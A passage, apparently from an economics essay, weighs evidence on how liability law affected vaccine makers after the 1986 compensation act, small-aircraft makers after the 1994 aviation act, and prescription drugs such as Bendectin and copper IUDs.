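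Philipson and colleagues calculate that cheaper DTP produced an 11% gain for buyers and sellers combined. They assume that demand for the vaccine was as sensitive to price as demand for prescription drugs that lose their patents. A 34% price cut would then raise sales by 68%, which is hard to believe for a vaccine that every state requires for school and that each child needs only a few times. If demand was much less sensitive to price, most of the gain came from lower legal costs, and the price cut led few additional children to get the vaccine.

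### Clinical trials

The Act could also have affected the development of new vaccines. In *Health Policy and Technological Change*, Finkelstein (2003) counted new clinical trials for each disease between 1983 and 1999 and studied three policies together: the 1986 Act, a 1991 federal recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and full coverage of flu shots from 1993 under Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. The policies led to 1.2 additional trials a year for each affected disease, relative to diseases that none of them affected. Finkelstein reports this as a 2.5-fold increase, based on an earlier rate of about 0.5 trials a year.

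Two of the three policies enlarged the market for a vaccine and had nothing to do with liability. Finkelstein separately estimates that the Act added about 0.8 trials a year for each disease. This effect is statistically significant, but only about half that of the other two policies. It is also an average of four very different results, which appear below beside the taxes that Philipson and colleagues report.

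| Vaccine group | Tax per dose from 1988 | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1987–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pertussis | $4.56 (as DTP) | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | $0.06 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | $4.44 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Polio | $0.29 (oral vaccine) | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Nearly all the growth in trials was for pertussis and for diphtheria and tetanus. The diphtheria and tetanus vaccine had faced very little liability, so relief from lawsuits probably doesn't explain its increase. A better explanation is that Finkelstein counted a trial of a combined vaccine once for every disease it covered, so a trial of a new DTP vaccine would have counted under both pertussis and diphtheria-tetanus. The effect of the Act may therefore be limited to a single product. MMR carried nearly as large a tax as DTP, but its trials didn't increase.

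Pertussis was also the disease for which a better vaccine was closest. In 1985 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, listed 14 diseases for which a new or improved vaccine would be valuable and looked feasible within a decade. Of the four groups in the table, only pertussis was on the list. Scientific progress might therefore have produced the extra trials without any change in the law. But trials for pertussis grew by about two a year more than trials for other diseases on the list. Relief from lawsuits probably helped, but only where companies already had a promising vaccine to test.

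Finkelstein found no increase in animal testing or patent applications. People in the industry told Finkelstein that companies often shelve a vaccine after animal tests because it won't make enough money. When the expected return rises, they can start testing it on people. This would explain why clinical trials increased within about two years while earlier research did not. The evidence on earlier research is limited because companies report animal tests less reliably than clinical trials, and patents matter less for vaccines than for other drugs. The finding also pools all three policies, so it provides little evidence about the Act by itself.

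Kim and colleagues studied the same question using data on 25 types of vaccine from 1980 to 1995. They found that the Act raised output by about 4 million doses a year for each affected vaccine. They also estimated that it raised trials by 1.4 a year, but the standard error was 0.9, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a slight fall to an increase of about three. They found that Medicare coverage of flu and hepatitis B vaccines added about 20 million doses and 3.2 trials a year. They conclude that vaccine development responds only to policies that increase demand.

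That conclusion is too strong. Kim and colleagues' estimate for the Act is larger than Finkelstein's, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. The two studies also differ in what they count. Finkelstein grouped vaccines by disease, followed trials until 1999, and included combined vaccines, which were a large part of the growth. Kim and colleagues grouped vaccines by product, followed trials until 1995, and left combinations of several types out of their count of trials.

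A more serious problem is the choice of comparison group. Kim and colleagues count the separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines as unaffected, but all three appear in Philipson and colleagues' list of vaccines taxed under the program. They also count the stand-alone pertussis vaccine as unaffected. If the Act helped the comparison group too, the study will understate the Act's effects. This probably explains why Kim and colleagues found no clear effect on prices. The measles and mumps vaccines in their comparison group became much cheaper, while two of their four affected vaccines, DT and oral polio, did not.

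For the number of doses, the error could go the other way. When a doctor switches from separate shots to MMR, the comparison group loses doses and the affected group gains them, even though no more children are protected. The measles epidemic of 1989 to 1991 also led Congress to expand free vaccination for children. The figure of 4 million doses therefore deserves little weight.

The Medicare result is less precise than it looks because it in effect rests on two diseases. Three of the four vaccines behind it are versions of the flu vaccine, and when a flu trial didn't specify a version, Kim and colleagues counted it once for each of the three.

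Both studies rely on the same four groups of childhood vaccines and the same change in the law, so the second is more a reanalysis of the first than an independent confirmation. Together they make it likely that the Act led to more late-stage testing of pertussis vaccines. They also suggest that a larger market does more for vaccine development than protection from lawsuits does.

### Safety and the acellular vaccine

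If lawsuits had been keeping vaccines safe, vaccines should have become more dangerous after the Act. Philipson and colleagues checked this using a federal database of adverse events, or illnesses reported after vaccination. The five vaccines introduced before the compensation program averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses, while the eight introduced afterward averaged 9.28. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

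This is weak reassurance. Anyone can file a report, nobody checks whether the vaccine caused the illness, and manufacturers file 42% of the reports. The comparison is also between vaccines for different diseases, so it can't show whether any of them would have been safer under the old rules. The "doses" figure counts all children of the recommended age, whether or not they had the vaccine.

This can be misleading. DTP has 4.35 reports per 100,000, while DTaP, the safer vaccine that replaced it, has 8.43. The DTP figure divides its reports by all young children between 1990 and 2006, including millions who never received DTP because DTaP had been replacing it since the mid-1990s. Including those children lowers the DTP rate and makes the vaccine look safe.

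DTaP is also the best test of whether liability speeds up or delays a safer product. Its pertussis component is acellular, meaning it is made from purified parts of the bacterium instead of whole cells. In Galasso and Luo's formula, lawsuits over a dangerous old product raise the return on a safer new one, so the lawsuits of the early 1980s should have sped up DTaP's development. But Finkelstein counts only two new trials of pertussis vaccines between 1983 and 1986 and none in 1987, followed by 14 in the three years from 1988, when the compensation program opened. The first acellular vaccine for infants won approval in 1996. The counts cover all pertussis vaccines, so they are only indirect evidence about the acellular one.

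The formula assumes that a safer product leads to fewer claims, which may not have been true here. Small children sometimes have convulsions unrelated to vaccines, and parents may still blame a recent shot. If many claims involved such illnesses, a safer vaccine would have led to nearly as many lawsuits as the old one. Launching it could even have increased claims over DTP, because plaintiffs could already sue a maker for failing to provide a safer alternative.

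Lawsuits may still have encouraged the earlier research. A vaccine takes 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to the market, so the trials of 1988 must have drawn on work that began well before the Act, possibly in response to the bad publicity and the first claims. Most plausibly, liability gave companies a reason to look for a better vaccine and also a reason not to bring it to market. The sudden jump in 1988 suggests that the second effect was stronger by the mid-1980s, though a single vaccine is too little evidence to be sure.

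Companies had a reason to finish developing acellular pertussis vaccines even without the threat of lawsuits. Danzon and Pereira point out that new vaccines compete mainly on quality, and that a federal recommendation can move most of the market to a better product. Because acellular vaccines were safer, they had a chance to replace DTP almost entirely. Few industries have an expert buyer who can shift the market this way.

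### Liability when a regulator already sets the standard

Philipson and colleagues use the vaccine program to support a broader argument: where a regulator demands more safety than lawsuits would, liability is merely a tax. A company facing lawsuits alone chooses the level of safety, s, that minimizes its total cost per dose,

c(s) + d(s),

where c(s) is the cost of production, which rises with safety, and d(s) is the expected cost of claims, which falls with it. The regulator then sets a minimum level. If the minimum is higher than the company's own choice, it is "binding", meaning that the company does what the regulator requires and no more. Removing liability then leaves safety unchanged and lowers the price.

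Suppose fear of lawsuits alone would lead a company to spend $3 a dose on safety, but FDA rules require $5 (these numbers are invented). The company spends $5 with or without liability, so paying claims of $4 a dose makes the vaccine more expensive without making it safer. If the FDA required only $2, removing liability would lower the price, but it would also cut safety spending from $3 to $2 and lead to more injuries.

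Liability also discourages overuse by people who underestimate a product's risks, as in Shavell's restaurant example. Philipson and colleagues reply that the FDA checks a product's safety and informs doctors and patients about it, so liability is not needed to discourage overuse. They apply the same reasoning to preemption, including for medical devices.

As evidence that the FDA's standard binds, they note that companies seldom run more trials than the agency demands, and that few lawsuits accuse a company of breaking FDA rules or misleading the agency. This is reasonable evidence about testing before approval, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of safety, such as the purity of each batch or how quickly a company investigates reports of harm. Philipson and colleagues accept that liability may make up for poor enforcement by the FDA, in which case removing liability could reduce safety.

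The argument also applies only at a single point in time. A regulator can require only what somebody has shown to be possible, and the FDA could not have insisted on an acellular vaccine before a company had developed one. A binding standard can still leave nobody with a reason to improve on it. Philipson and colleagues also acknowledge that the program may have reduced the incentive to invest in the safety of a particular vaccine while increasing research more generally.

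Liability is a form of insurance for the people a product harms, and the compensation fund took over that role for vaccines. If a company were protected from lawsuits in the same way without a fund, the people it harmed would bear the losses. Vaccines are also unusual because they protect people who never receive them, by limiting the spread of disease. The maker can't charge those people, so society loses far more than the maker when a vaccine disappears. These conditions are close to ideal for limiting lawsuits, and the case is weaker for a product that lacks any of them.

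### The 2026 bill to remove the protection

The Act's protection is now in dispute. In 2026 Republican Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky proposed the End the Vaccine Carveout Act, which would let people sue vaccine makers in state or federal court without first applying to the compensation program. It would also remove the separate legal protection for COVID-19 vaccines. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, has begun his own initiative on vaccine injuries (Aboulenein, *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*).

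Reason's opinion column *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* argues that the bill would bring back the problems of the 1980s. Its main example is LYMErix, a Lyme disease vaccine that the FDA approved in 1998. The government had not recommended it for routine use, so the compensation program did not cover it. In 1999 a law firm sued on behalf of 121 people who blamed the vaccine for arthritis and other illnesses. An FDA review in 2001 found no proof that the vaccine was dangerous, but the manufacturer withdrew it the next year. The company later settled, paying $1m in legal fees and nothing to the plaintiffs.

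The LYMErix case shows that lawsuits can threaten a vaccine even when regulators find no evidence of harm, but it is weaker evidence about why the vaccine left the market. The missing recommendation left LYMErix without legal protection and also without the steady demand that routine vaccines have. Danzon and Pereira found that recommended vaccines were much less likely to leave the market. Poor sales and bad publicity might have driven LYMErix off the market without a lawsuit.

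The bill's effect would depend heavily on how courts treat claims with little scientific support. By 2010 people had filed more than 5,000 autism claims with the program, many of them tied to the controversy over thimerosal, a preservative. The FDA and several medical bodies had found that thimerosal does not cause autism. Under the bill, claims like these could go straight to a jury. A manufacturer can't prevent such claims by making a safer vaccine, so the claims would raise its costs without giving it a reason to take more care.

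In the 1980s, the companies that stayed in the market covered such costs by raising the price of DTP from less than $1 to about $15. That would be harder today for some older vaccines. Danzon and Pereira describe a federal rule that limits price increases to inflation for vaccines the government was already buying under contract in 1993. A company that can't raise its price enough has a stronger reason to leave. But the remaining suppliers have more bargaining power than suppliers did in the crowded industry of the 1970s, and the government could relax the limit to keep them.

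The program has paid about $5.4bn since 1988 and its fund holds more than $4bn, according to Reason, but the law allows only eight special masters and a backlog of claims has built up. A competing proposal, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, would keep the program, appoint more special masters, increase compensation and open the program to people with pending claims over COVID-19 vaccines.

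## Small aircraft and the US liability limit of 1994

Congress protected vaccine makers while a few of them were still in business, but it acted for the makers of small aircraft only after most of their production had stopped. Small aircraft are part of general aviation, which covers all civil flying except the airlines, from flying lessons to crop dusting and company jets. American manufacturers sold about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that sales of piston-engine planes, the kind most private pilots fly, fell from about 14,000 to 555.

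Liability costs rose as sales fell. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a review of the industry for Congress, cites a trade association study which found that spending on claims and legal defense rose from $24m in 1976 to $210m in 1986. By the end of 1986 Cessna and Beech, two of the three big makers, had closed most of their production lines for single-engine piston planes. The third, Piper, filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

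### Claims over old aircraft

Lawsuits against aircraft makers multiplied after California's Supreme Court adopted strict product liability in 1963, in a case about a power tool. *Planes, Claims and Automobiles*, in Works in Progress, traces the idea to a judge's 1944 opinion about an exploding Coke bottle. Almost all the aviation lawsuits were about design (Tarry and Truitt 1995, *Rhetoric and Reality*), so aviation too is mainly an example of rising exposure to liability rather than a clean switch to strict liability.

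Manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits was unusually large because planes last for decades and the law set no time limit on claims. Cessna and Piper had been building planes since 1927 and Beech since 1932, and the three companies could be sued over every one still flying. Cessna made no piston planes for eight years after 1986 but still spent almost $25m a year defending lawsuits, at least one over a 47-year-old plane. It had once spent about as much each year on research and development.

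Many of these claims had little to do with bad design. Beech reviewed 203 crashes over four years and reported that federal investigators had attributed none of them to a design or manufacturing defect. The average claim was still $10m. Beech won most of the cases but spent an average of $530,000 on each, or more than $100m in total. This was the company's own study, but the investigators' findings were public. If the study is right, a safer design would have saved Beech very little, because people sued after crashes whether or not a defect had caused them.

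The three makers said in 1987 that liability cost them between $70,000 and $100,000 for each aircraft they built. This figure divides the cost of claims involving the whole existing fleet by a small number of new planes. It can't have been the extra cost of a typical single-engine plane, which sold for an average of about $112,000 even in 1990. The industry's $210m liability bill for 1986 would come to about $12,000 a plane at 1978 sales and $226,000 a plane at 1994 sales. Falling sales therefore raised the cost per plane, whatever caused the fall.

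In theory, a company deciding whether to build another plane should count only the claims that plane will bring, because stopping production does not reduce claims over planes already sold, as Cessna found. In practice, old claims also discourage new production, because they use up cash that could have paid for a new model and make lenders and buyers wary of the whole company. A few bad verdicts could have been ruinous, because insurers had largely withdrawn. Piper was paying all its own claims by 1987, and Beech was paying the first $100m a year.

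### Recession, overproduction and used planes

Tarry and Truitt, two political scientists, think overproduction by the makers caused much of the industry's decline. In the late 1970s, dealers bought planes to resell at a profit as inflation pushed prices up. Flight schools ordered more because veterans were rushing to use a federal training subsidy that seemed about to end. The economy then weakened, just as there was a surplus of planes. Fuel prices jumped in 1979, banks' prime lending rate reached 19% in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. Congress later repealed a tax credit that had made planes cheaper for businesses, and for a time charged a luxury tax.

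Small-aircraft production had already slumped once, from nearly 16,000 planes in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970, well before the worst of the lawsuits. Tarry and Truitt conclude that liability made the later collapse deeper and perhaps longer, but was not its most important cause.

Their account explains the early 1980s much better than the following decade. The economy grew for most of that decade, yet in 1994 the makers sold only about an eighth as many planes as at the bottom of the previous slump. Interest in flying had also declined. Student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994, and expensive new planes can explain only part of that drop, because people can learn in old ones.

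Used planes competed with new ones and also made liability costs more damaging to the makers. A small plane can fly for 30 years or more, and according to GAO the new models offered few important advances. A buyer who didn't want to pay for the makers' lawsuits could buy a plane from the 1970s. If old planes had worn out quickly, the same liability costs would have raised prices but probably lost the makers far fewer sales.

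Most of the testimony on the causes of the decline came from people with a stake in the answer. Cessna's chairman called liability "the sole reason" for closing the single-engine lines, but he was asking Congress for protection at the time. GAO consulted six experts, who rated the price of new aircraft as the biggest factor. Three of the six came from aviation associations, including the manufacturers' and pilots' groups that had campaigned for the new law.

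Cessna kept building business jets under the same liability law, which is more informative than its testimony. Business jets are flown by professional pilots, who crash much less often, and their higher profit margins help absorb claims. This fits the liability explanation, though businesses were also better able than private pilots to withstand a recession. Recession and overproduction probably started the collapse, and liability then did much to prevent a recovery. Tarry and Truitt report that attempts to separate the causes statistically had been largely unsuccessful.

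### What the 1994 Act changed

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars lawsuits against an aircraft's maker over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the plane's first delivery. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. A replacement part has its own 18-year limit, so the maker of a new propeller on an old plane can still be sued. About 65% of the fleet was already old enough for the exemption when the Act passed.

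The exemption has four exceptions. People can still sue if the maker hid safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs, or misrepresented it. Passengers traveling for emergency medical treatment can sue, and so can people on the ground. A maker must also honor any written warranty that lasts longer than 18 years.

The exceptions for patients and people on the ground reflect how the Act passed. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed it, but 92% of pilots supported it, according to the head of their main association. Pilots were the most likely victims of a crash, and they were willing to give up their right to sue in return for cheaper planes and a healthier industry, a trade that patients and bystanders had not agreed to. In Shavell's terms, the Act limited liability toward customers, who know something about the risk, and kept it for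 strangers.

Congress also relied on the fact that the FAA supervises aircraft closely. Philipson and colleagues make a similar argument about vaccines. Every plane has an annual inspection, and the FAA can order repairs or ground an entire model. Supporters of the Act argued that 18 years of this supervision would expose almost any design defect.

The Beech V-tail Bonanza is an awkward case for that argument. Its tail had a history of failing in flight, usually fatally, and according to Rodriguez, Beech denied the problem for more than 25 years before two prominent court cases. Rodriguez thinks the exception for concealment would cover this. A California court let victims of a 1998 crash sue over a helicopter built in 1976 because Bell Helicopter had not told the FAA about at least five military crashes involving the same part. But plaintiffs must give specific facts about the concealment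 when they sue, which is difficult if the company has hidden them well.

### A partial recovery

Lawsuits fell sharply. One large manufacturer told GAO that it was defending about 80 cases in 2001, down from about 900 in the early 1980s, though some of that drop may have come before the Act. Cessna's general counsel gave a more useful comparison in 1997, estimating that new suits were being filed at less than half the average rate of the five years before the Act.

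Cessna had promised to resume production if Congress acted, and it opened a new plant in Kansas in 1996. By 2001 it had shipped 3,000 single-engine planes. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995 and expanded. Across the industry, annual shipments tripled from 928 in 1994 to 2,816 in 2000, and shipments of piston planes nearly quadrupled.

Even so, output in 2000 was only 16% of the 1978 level. The average price of a new piston plane rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, a 25% increase after inflation. Manufacturers told GAO that they were building more advanced planes, which accounts for at least part of the increase. Cessna's basic model, the 172, was $3,000 cheaper in 1997 than in 1986 after inflation.

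The economy was also booming, and companies had begun to buy shares in business jets instead of whole aircraft. GAO's experts thought this "fractional ownership" had contributed most to general aviation's recent growth, but they ranked the Act first for the recovery in manufacturing. Shared jets do little to explain the return of small piston planes. Cessna's new plant is the clearest effect of the Act, although Cessna had made a public promise to Congress and had reasons to keep it besides the change in its legal costs.

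The best evidence on new designs comes from Unison Industries, which made ignition systems. Before 1985 it was developing an electronic system that would have improved engine performance and cut maintenance. It shelved the project because a better ignition could make its older ones, which were widely used in planes, look defective in court. After the Act passed, Unison spent more than $3m bringing an electronic system to market, and it told Congress that it would not have done so without the Act. Australian Aviation's *Is Liability Insurance Ruining US GA* (1986) had already reported that American aircraft makers had the same fear, and car engineers described it too.

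A limit on claims over old products reduces that fear, because a new design can no longer be used as evidence in many of the old cases. The Act is a weaker explanation for planes from new companies, which have no old planes to be sued over and get no protection for their own products until those are 18 years old. The makers' association reported that research and development spending rose by more than 150% after 1994, but NASA and the FAA started a joint program to develop technology for small planes that same year. The rise is still consistent with the pattern among American manufacturers in the 1980s, when research fell at very high liability costs.

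### The aging fleet

When new planes become expensive, people keep flying old ones. About 150,000 fixed-wing planes were in active use in 1994. Replacing them would have taken more than 160 years at that year's rate of sales, compared with about 12 years at the 1978 rate, even after subtracting exports from the 1978 sales. *Product Liability and Innovation* (National Academies, 1994) puts exports at roughly 30% of American planes.

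Liability can make the products in use more dangerous even if it makes each new model safer. If aircraft makers covered claims over old planes by charging more for new ones, buyers of new planes were paying for accidents in old ones. The owner of a 1965 plane could still sue the maker but paid nothing extra. This gave owners a reason to keep old planes even when replacing them would have been safer.

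Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated the damage using data on the whole fleet and on individual aircraft models. They found that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% from 1981 to 2000, and that higher prices pushed buyers toward home-built kit planes, which have higher accident and death rates. Owners registered more new single-engine kit planes than factory-built ones between 1989 and 1992. The owner of a kit plane is usually its builder, so there may be no large manufacturer to sue after a crash.

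GAO reports that the accident rate fell from about 10 per 100,000 flight hours in 1982 to about 7 in 1998. The estimate implies that the rate would have fallen further with a younger fleet. If aging added 30% to the rate, for example, the 1998 figure would have been about 5.4 without it.

Liability's share of this harm depends on how much it contributed to the fleet's aging. Nelson and Drews attribute a 90% fall in sales to a 775% rise in liability expenses between 1976 and 1986, which exactly matches the increase from $24m to $210m in the trade association's study. But a recession, a glut of planes and falling interest in flying also reduced sales in those years. If liability caused half the aging, its share of the harm would be nearer 12–18%. The figure of 25–35% is best read as an upper limit on the share of harm that liability caused by aging the fleet.

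Even the effect of age looks rather large. GAO found that mechanical failure played a part in 25% of nonfatal accidents and 13% of fatal ones between 1994 and 1998, while most of the rest involved pilot error. If aging raised accidents by 30%, it caused about 23% of all accidents. Wear and tear could explain that share only if it caused almost every mechanical failure. Old planes may also lack instruments and warning systems that help pilots avoid mistakes. Or they may attract less experienced pilots, in which case some of the apparent effect of age would be due to the pilots.

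### When owners and makers both affect safety

Limiting liability could also change how people fly the planes they already have. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) studied this using the Act's cutoff at an aircraft age of 18 years. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. It can affect both aircraft makers, who influence safety through design, and owners, who influence it through maintenance, training and decisions about when to fly.

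In the model, Π is the probability that no accident happens. It rises with the owner's effort, e, and with the maker's effort, q. An accident causes a loss L, and the maker pays a share s of it. The owner chooses e to minimize

(1 − s)(1 − Π)L + g(e),

while the maker chooses q to minimize

s(1 − Π)L + C(q),

where g(e) and C(q) are the costs of their efforts. Each of them counts only their own share of the loss.

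Suppose an accident costs $1m. The owner can reduce the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points with an extra inspection, and the maker can reduce it by the same amount by changing the design. Each precaution costs $600 and prevents $1,000 of expected loss, so both are worth taking.

| Maker's share of the loss | Owner's saving from the inspection | Maker's saving from the design change | Who takes the $600 precaution |
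|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $1,000 | Maker only |
| 50% | $500 | $500 | Neither |
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 | Owner only |

In the model, no way of dividing the loss between the maker and the owner gets both to take precautions. Reducing the maker's share makes owners more careful and makers less careful, so the accident rate could rise or fall. The model leaves out two things that weaken this conclusion. Pilots have a strong reason to avoid fatal crashes under any rule, because no award can compensate them for dying, and courts can reduce awards to careless pilots.

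A change in liability law usually affects makers and owners at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whose behavior changed the accident rate. The age-18 cutoff avoids this problem. Planes of the same model share a design, which the maker settled at least 18 years before the exemption applies. When a plane turns 18, its owner loses the right to sue the maker, but the design stays the same. Any sudden change in accidents at that age must therefore come from owners, pilots or mechanics. Because the design is already fixed, the study can't show whether makers design safer planes when they expect to pay for accidents.

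### What happened when planes turned 18

Tabarrok reports in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that the chance of an accident fell by 13.6% once a plane's maker was exempt from liability. He attributes this largely to modest changes in how much people flew and what kind of flying they did.

Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 draft of the study describes the method and gives a somewhat smaller estimate, of about 11%. They started with federal records of about 210,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Because only about 0.7% of planes have an accident in a given year, they drew a sample of 20,000 planes, half of which had crashed at some point, and weighted the results to match the real proportions. They then compared the change in accidents after 1994 among planes more than 18 years old with the change among younger planes, allowing for the year, the model, the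 date of manufacture and the gradual effects of age.

They repeated the analysis using only planes that turned 18 after the Act passed, and again found a fall of about 11%. When they pretended the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. These checks make it fairly likely that the Act reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The main estimate in the draft is about twice its standard error, so the true fall could be anything from about 1% to 23%. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 found a fall of 16%, which was not statistically significant.

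The evidence on flying habits is mixed. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5% once owners could no longer sue. Average hours flown also seemed to fall, but the change was not statistically significant. The share of flying done at night dropped by about two-thirds, from 13%. That drop is surprisingly large for a response to losing the right to sue, and the survey behind it covered only two years after the Act.

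Helland and Tabarrok wanted to study the precautions owners took, but their data covered only planes that had crashed, which could underrepresent careful owners. They therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, on the theory that such accidents happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, crews in exempt planes were about 5 percentage points more likely to be wearing seat belts and 13 points more likely to have filed a flight plan, and their planes were 14 points more likely to have been inspected in the past year.

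These three results weren't adjusted for differences between years, so they would also include any general trend toward seat belts or flight plans among all pilots. With that adjustment, a combined measure of precautions rose by about 10% in the weather accidents but by less than 2% in accidents of all kinds. Owners probably became more careful, but it is unclear by how much.

Mechanics may have become more careful too. Helland and Tabarrok assume that injured people could rarely recover money from anyone else once the maker was exempt. But Rodriguez reports that plaintiffs' lawyers targeted maintenance shops and businesses that rent out planes, and that insurance premiums for some of them tripled. A shop facing higher premiums has good reason to insist on an inspection. Some of the fall in accidents may therefore have come from moving liability to people who could still make an old plane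 safer.

The draft and the published version also differ on which accidents became rarer. In the draft, minor accidents fell by an implausible nearly 100%, while serious accidents didn't fall at all. Helland and Tabarrok put little weight on this because minor accidents were so few. In the published version, both minor and major accidents not involving mechanical failure fell. The draft's estimate that the Act led to 58 fewer deaths a year assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the others, which its own breakdown doesn't support. A drop in minor accidents might also partly reflect less reporting, since an owner who can't sue has less use for an official record.

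Where accidents fell because people flew less, people gave up trips they valued. By Shavell's reasoning, the reduction in flying can still be an improvement if some of those trips were worth less than the danger they created. Helland and Tabarrok acknowledge that the result may not apply to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots are well informed about safety. Pilots also have much more control than most consumers over whether a product hurts them.

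### The missing evidence on design

The accident record provides little evidence of whether liability had improved the planes themselves. In a chapter of *The Liability Maze*, Robert Martin found that fatal accident rates fell more slowly in 1970–89, after strict liability arrived, than in 1950–69. Tarry and Truitt reply that safety gains come easily in a young industry and get more expensive as it matures. The official rates after 1994 are also hard to interpret, because the FAA changed how it collected flight-hour data in 1995.

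A better test would compare planes designed before and after the Act, but even that would show only the effect of a small change in makers' incentives. GAO puts the average life of a single-engine plane at 28 years, so the Act removes liability for the last ten. If expected claims are the same every year and the maker discounts future costs at 7%, those ten years account for only about 17% of the liability it expects when it sells the plane.

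## Prescription drugs: withdrawals, warnings and lawsuits

A drug company usually can't fix a drug's design the way an aircraft maker can strengthen a weak tail and go on selling the same model. A drug's side effects tend to come from the same molecule as its benefits, and a different molecule is a different drug. American courts have therefore mostly not applied strict liability to drug design. Drug companies still pay large sums to injured patients, but mainly over what they told doctors.

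### Why most drug lawsuits are about warnings

The exception for drugs comes from a comment on the strict product liability rule in the American Law Institute's second *Restatement* (1965). The comment covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe for their intended use but which are useful enough to sell anyway. Drugs are the standard example. Philipson and colleagues report that courts have generally read the comment as barring claims that a drug's design was defective. Patients can still sue over a contaminated batch, but the FDA regulates drug factories closely and such cases are uncommon.

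Most of the remaining claims are for failure to warn. The company pays if it did not disclose a side effect that it knew or should have known about, a test close to negligence. As the Institute of Medicine's *Contraceptive Research and Development* (1996) explains, the law treats a drug company as an expert that has all the reliable information it could have obtained, but does not hold it strictly liable for risks that were unknown and unexpected. A company that tests its drug properly and discloses what it finds should therefore owe nothing for the harm that remains. The warning goes to the doctor, whom lawyers call a "learned intermediary", so these cases depend on what the doctor knew rather than what the patient knew.

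Liability for missing warnings gives drug companies a reason to list every possible risk, because adding one to a label has little legal downside, while leaving one out can lead to very large damages. A doctor reading a very long list may miss the one warning that matters. The FDA controls the label and can forbid a company to add a warning, yet according to Philipson and colleagues a court can still hold the company liable for leaving it out. A company that breaks FDA rules is badly exposed to lawsuits, but courts treat those rules as a minimum, so obeying them does not protect it from liability.

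### Brand-name drugs and generic copies

In 2006 the FDA said that its approval of a drug's label should preempt lawsuits under state law. The Supreme Court rejected this for brand-name drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), though it had accepted preemption for some medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. A brand-name company can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change, so it can comply with both federal and state law.

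A generic drug maker must use the brand-name drug's label and cannot change it on its own, so the Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that federal law preempts failure-to-warn claims against generic makers. In *PLIVA v. Mensing and Its Implications*, Wolfman and Feldman contrast this ruling with *Wyeth*, decided only two years earlier. *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended the protection to design claims. Lindenfeld (2017) concludes that these decisions essentially barred product liability suits against generic makers.

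Two patients injured in the same way by the same drug can now have different legal rights, depending on which version the pharmacist supplied. Economists rarely get such a clear comparison, but most writing on these rulings is legal commentary, and their effect on safety or research seems to be largely unmeasured.

Even a good study of generic makers would reveal little about innovation, since they copy drugs that other companies invented and don't control the warnings. The rulings may matter more for brand-name companies. Once generics have taken most of a drug's sales, the brand-name company can still update the label but faces fewer claims over it, so it has less reason to keep studying the drug's risks. A few courts have reduced this problem by letting patients who took a generic sue the brand-name company whose warning their doctor relied on.

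### Bendectin

Bendectin was the only prescription drug with FDA approval for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy. *Regulation, Litigation, and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Jaffe, 1994) reports that women used it in more than 30 million pregnancies after its launch in 1956. From 1969, articles in scientific journals suggested that it might cause birth defects. No sound study confirmed this, and the FDA continued to affirm its safety, but families brought nearly 1,700 lawsuits. The manufacturer won almost every case that went to court, and *Bendectin on Trial* (Sanders) notes that nobody collected any damages in twenty years. The company withdrew the drug anyway in 1983, when it was spending $18m a year on legal fees and insurance and annual sales were $20m.

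Even a harmless drug could attract this many claims. About 3% of babies have a birth defect whether or not their mothers took the drug, so 30 million pregnancies would produce about 900,000 affected babies by chance. If one in 500 of those families sued, the company would face 1,800 lawsuits.

The rate of birth defects did not fall after Bendectin left the market. This is consistent with the drug being harmless, although a small effect could easily be missed in national figures. Women with severe nausea had lost their only approved treatment. The drug industry's association estimated that hospital care for such cases cost nearly $40m a year, but some of those women would have needed it even with Bendectin.

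Strict liability should not be blamed for this, because a plaintiff must prove under both strict liability and negligence that the product caused the injury, and the Bendectin plaintiffs could not. The expense came from arguing the same scientific question in case after case, and more care by the manufacturer would not have reduced it. Withdrawing the drug prevented suits over later pregnancies but did not end those over earlier ones. A better remedy came in 1993, when the Supreme Court ruled in one of the Bendectin cases, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, that federal judges must check whether scientific testimony rests on valid methods.

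### Contraceptives after the Dalkon Shield

The lawsuits over contraceptives began with the Dalkon Shield, a product that had injured people. It was an intrauterine device (IUD), a small contraceptive that a doctor places in the womb. Its maker, A.H. Robins, stopped selling it in 1974 after reports of side effects, and Viscusi counts 210,000 people who eventually made claims.

The lawsuits then spread to other IUDs. The Institute of Medicine describes the newer copper devices as a major improvement in safety, but liability insurance for IUDs became essentially unavailable in America, and by the late 1980s only one IUD was still sold there. G.D. Searle's Copper-7 had annual sales of $11m. The company spent $1.5m in a single year successfully defending four lawsuits over the device, then stopped selling it. Sheldon Segal, a biochemist who worked on contraceptives including Norplant, writes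 that no scientific evidence of faulty design supported the claims over copper devices.

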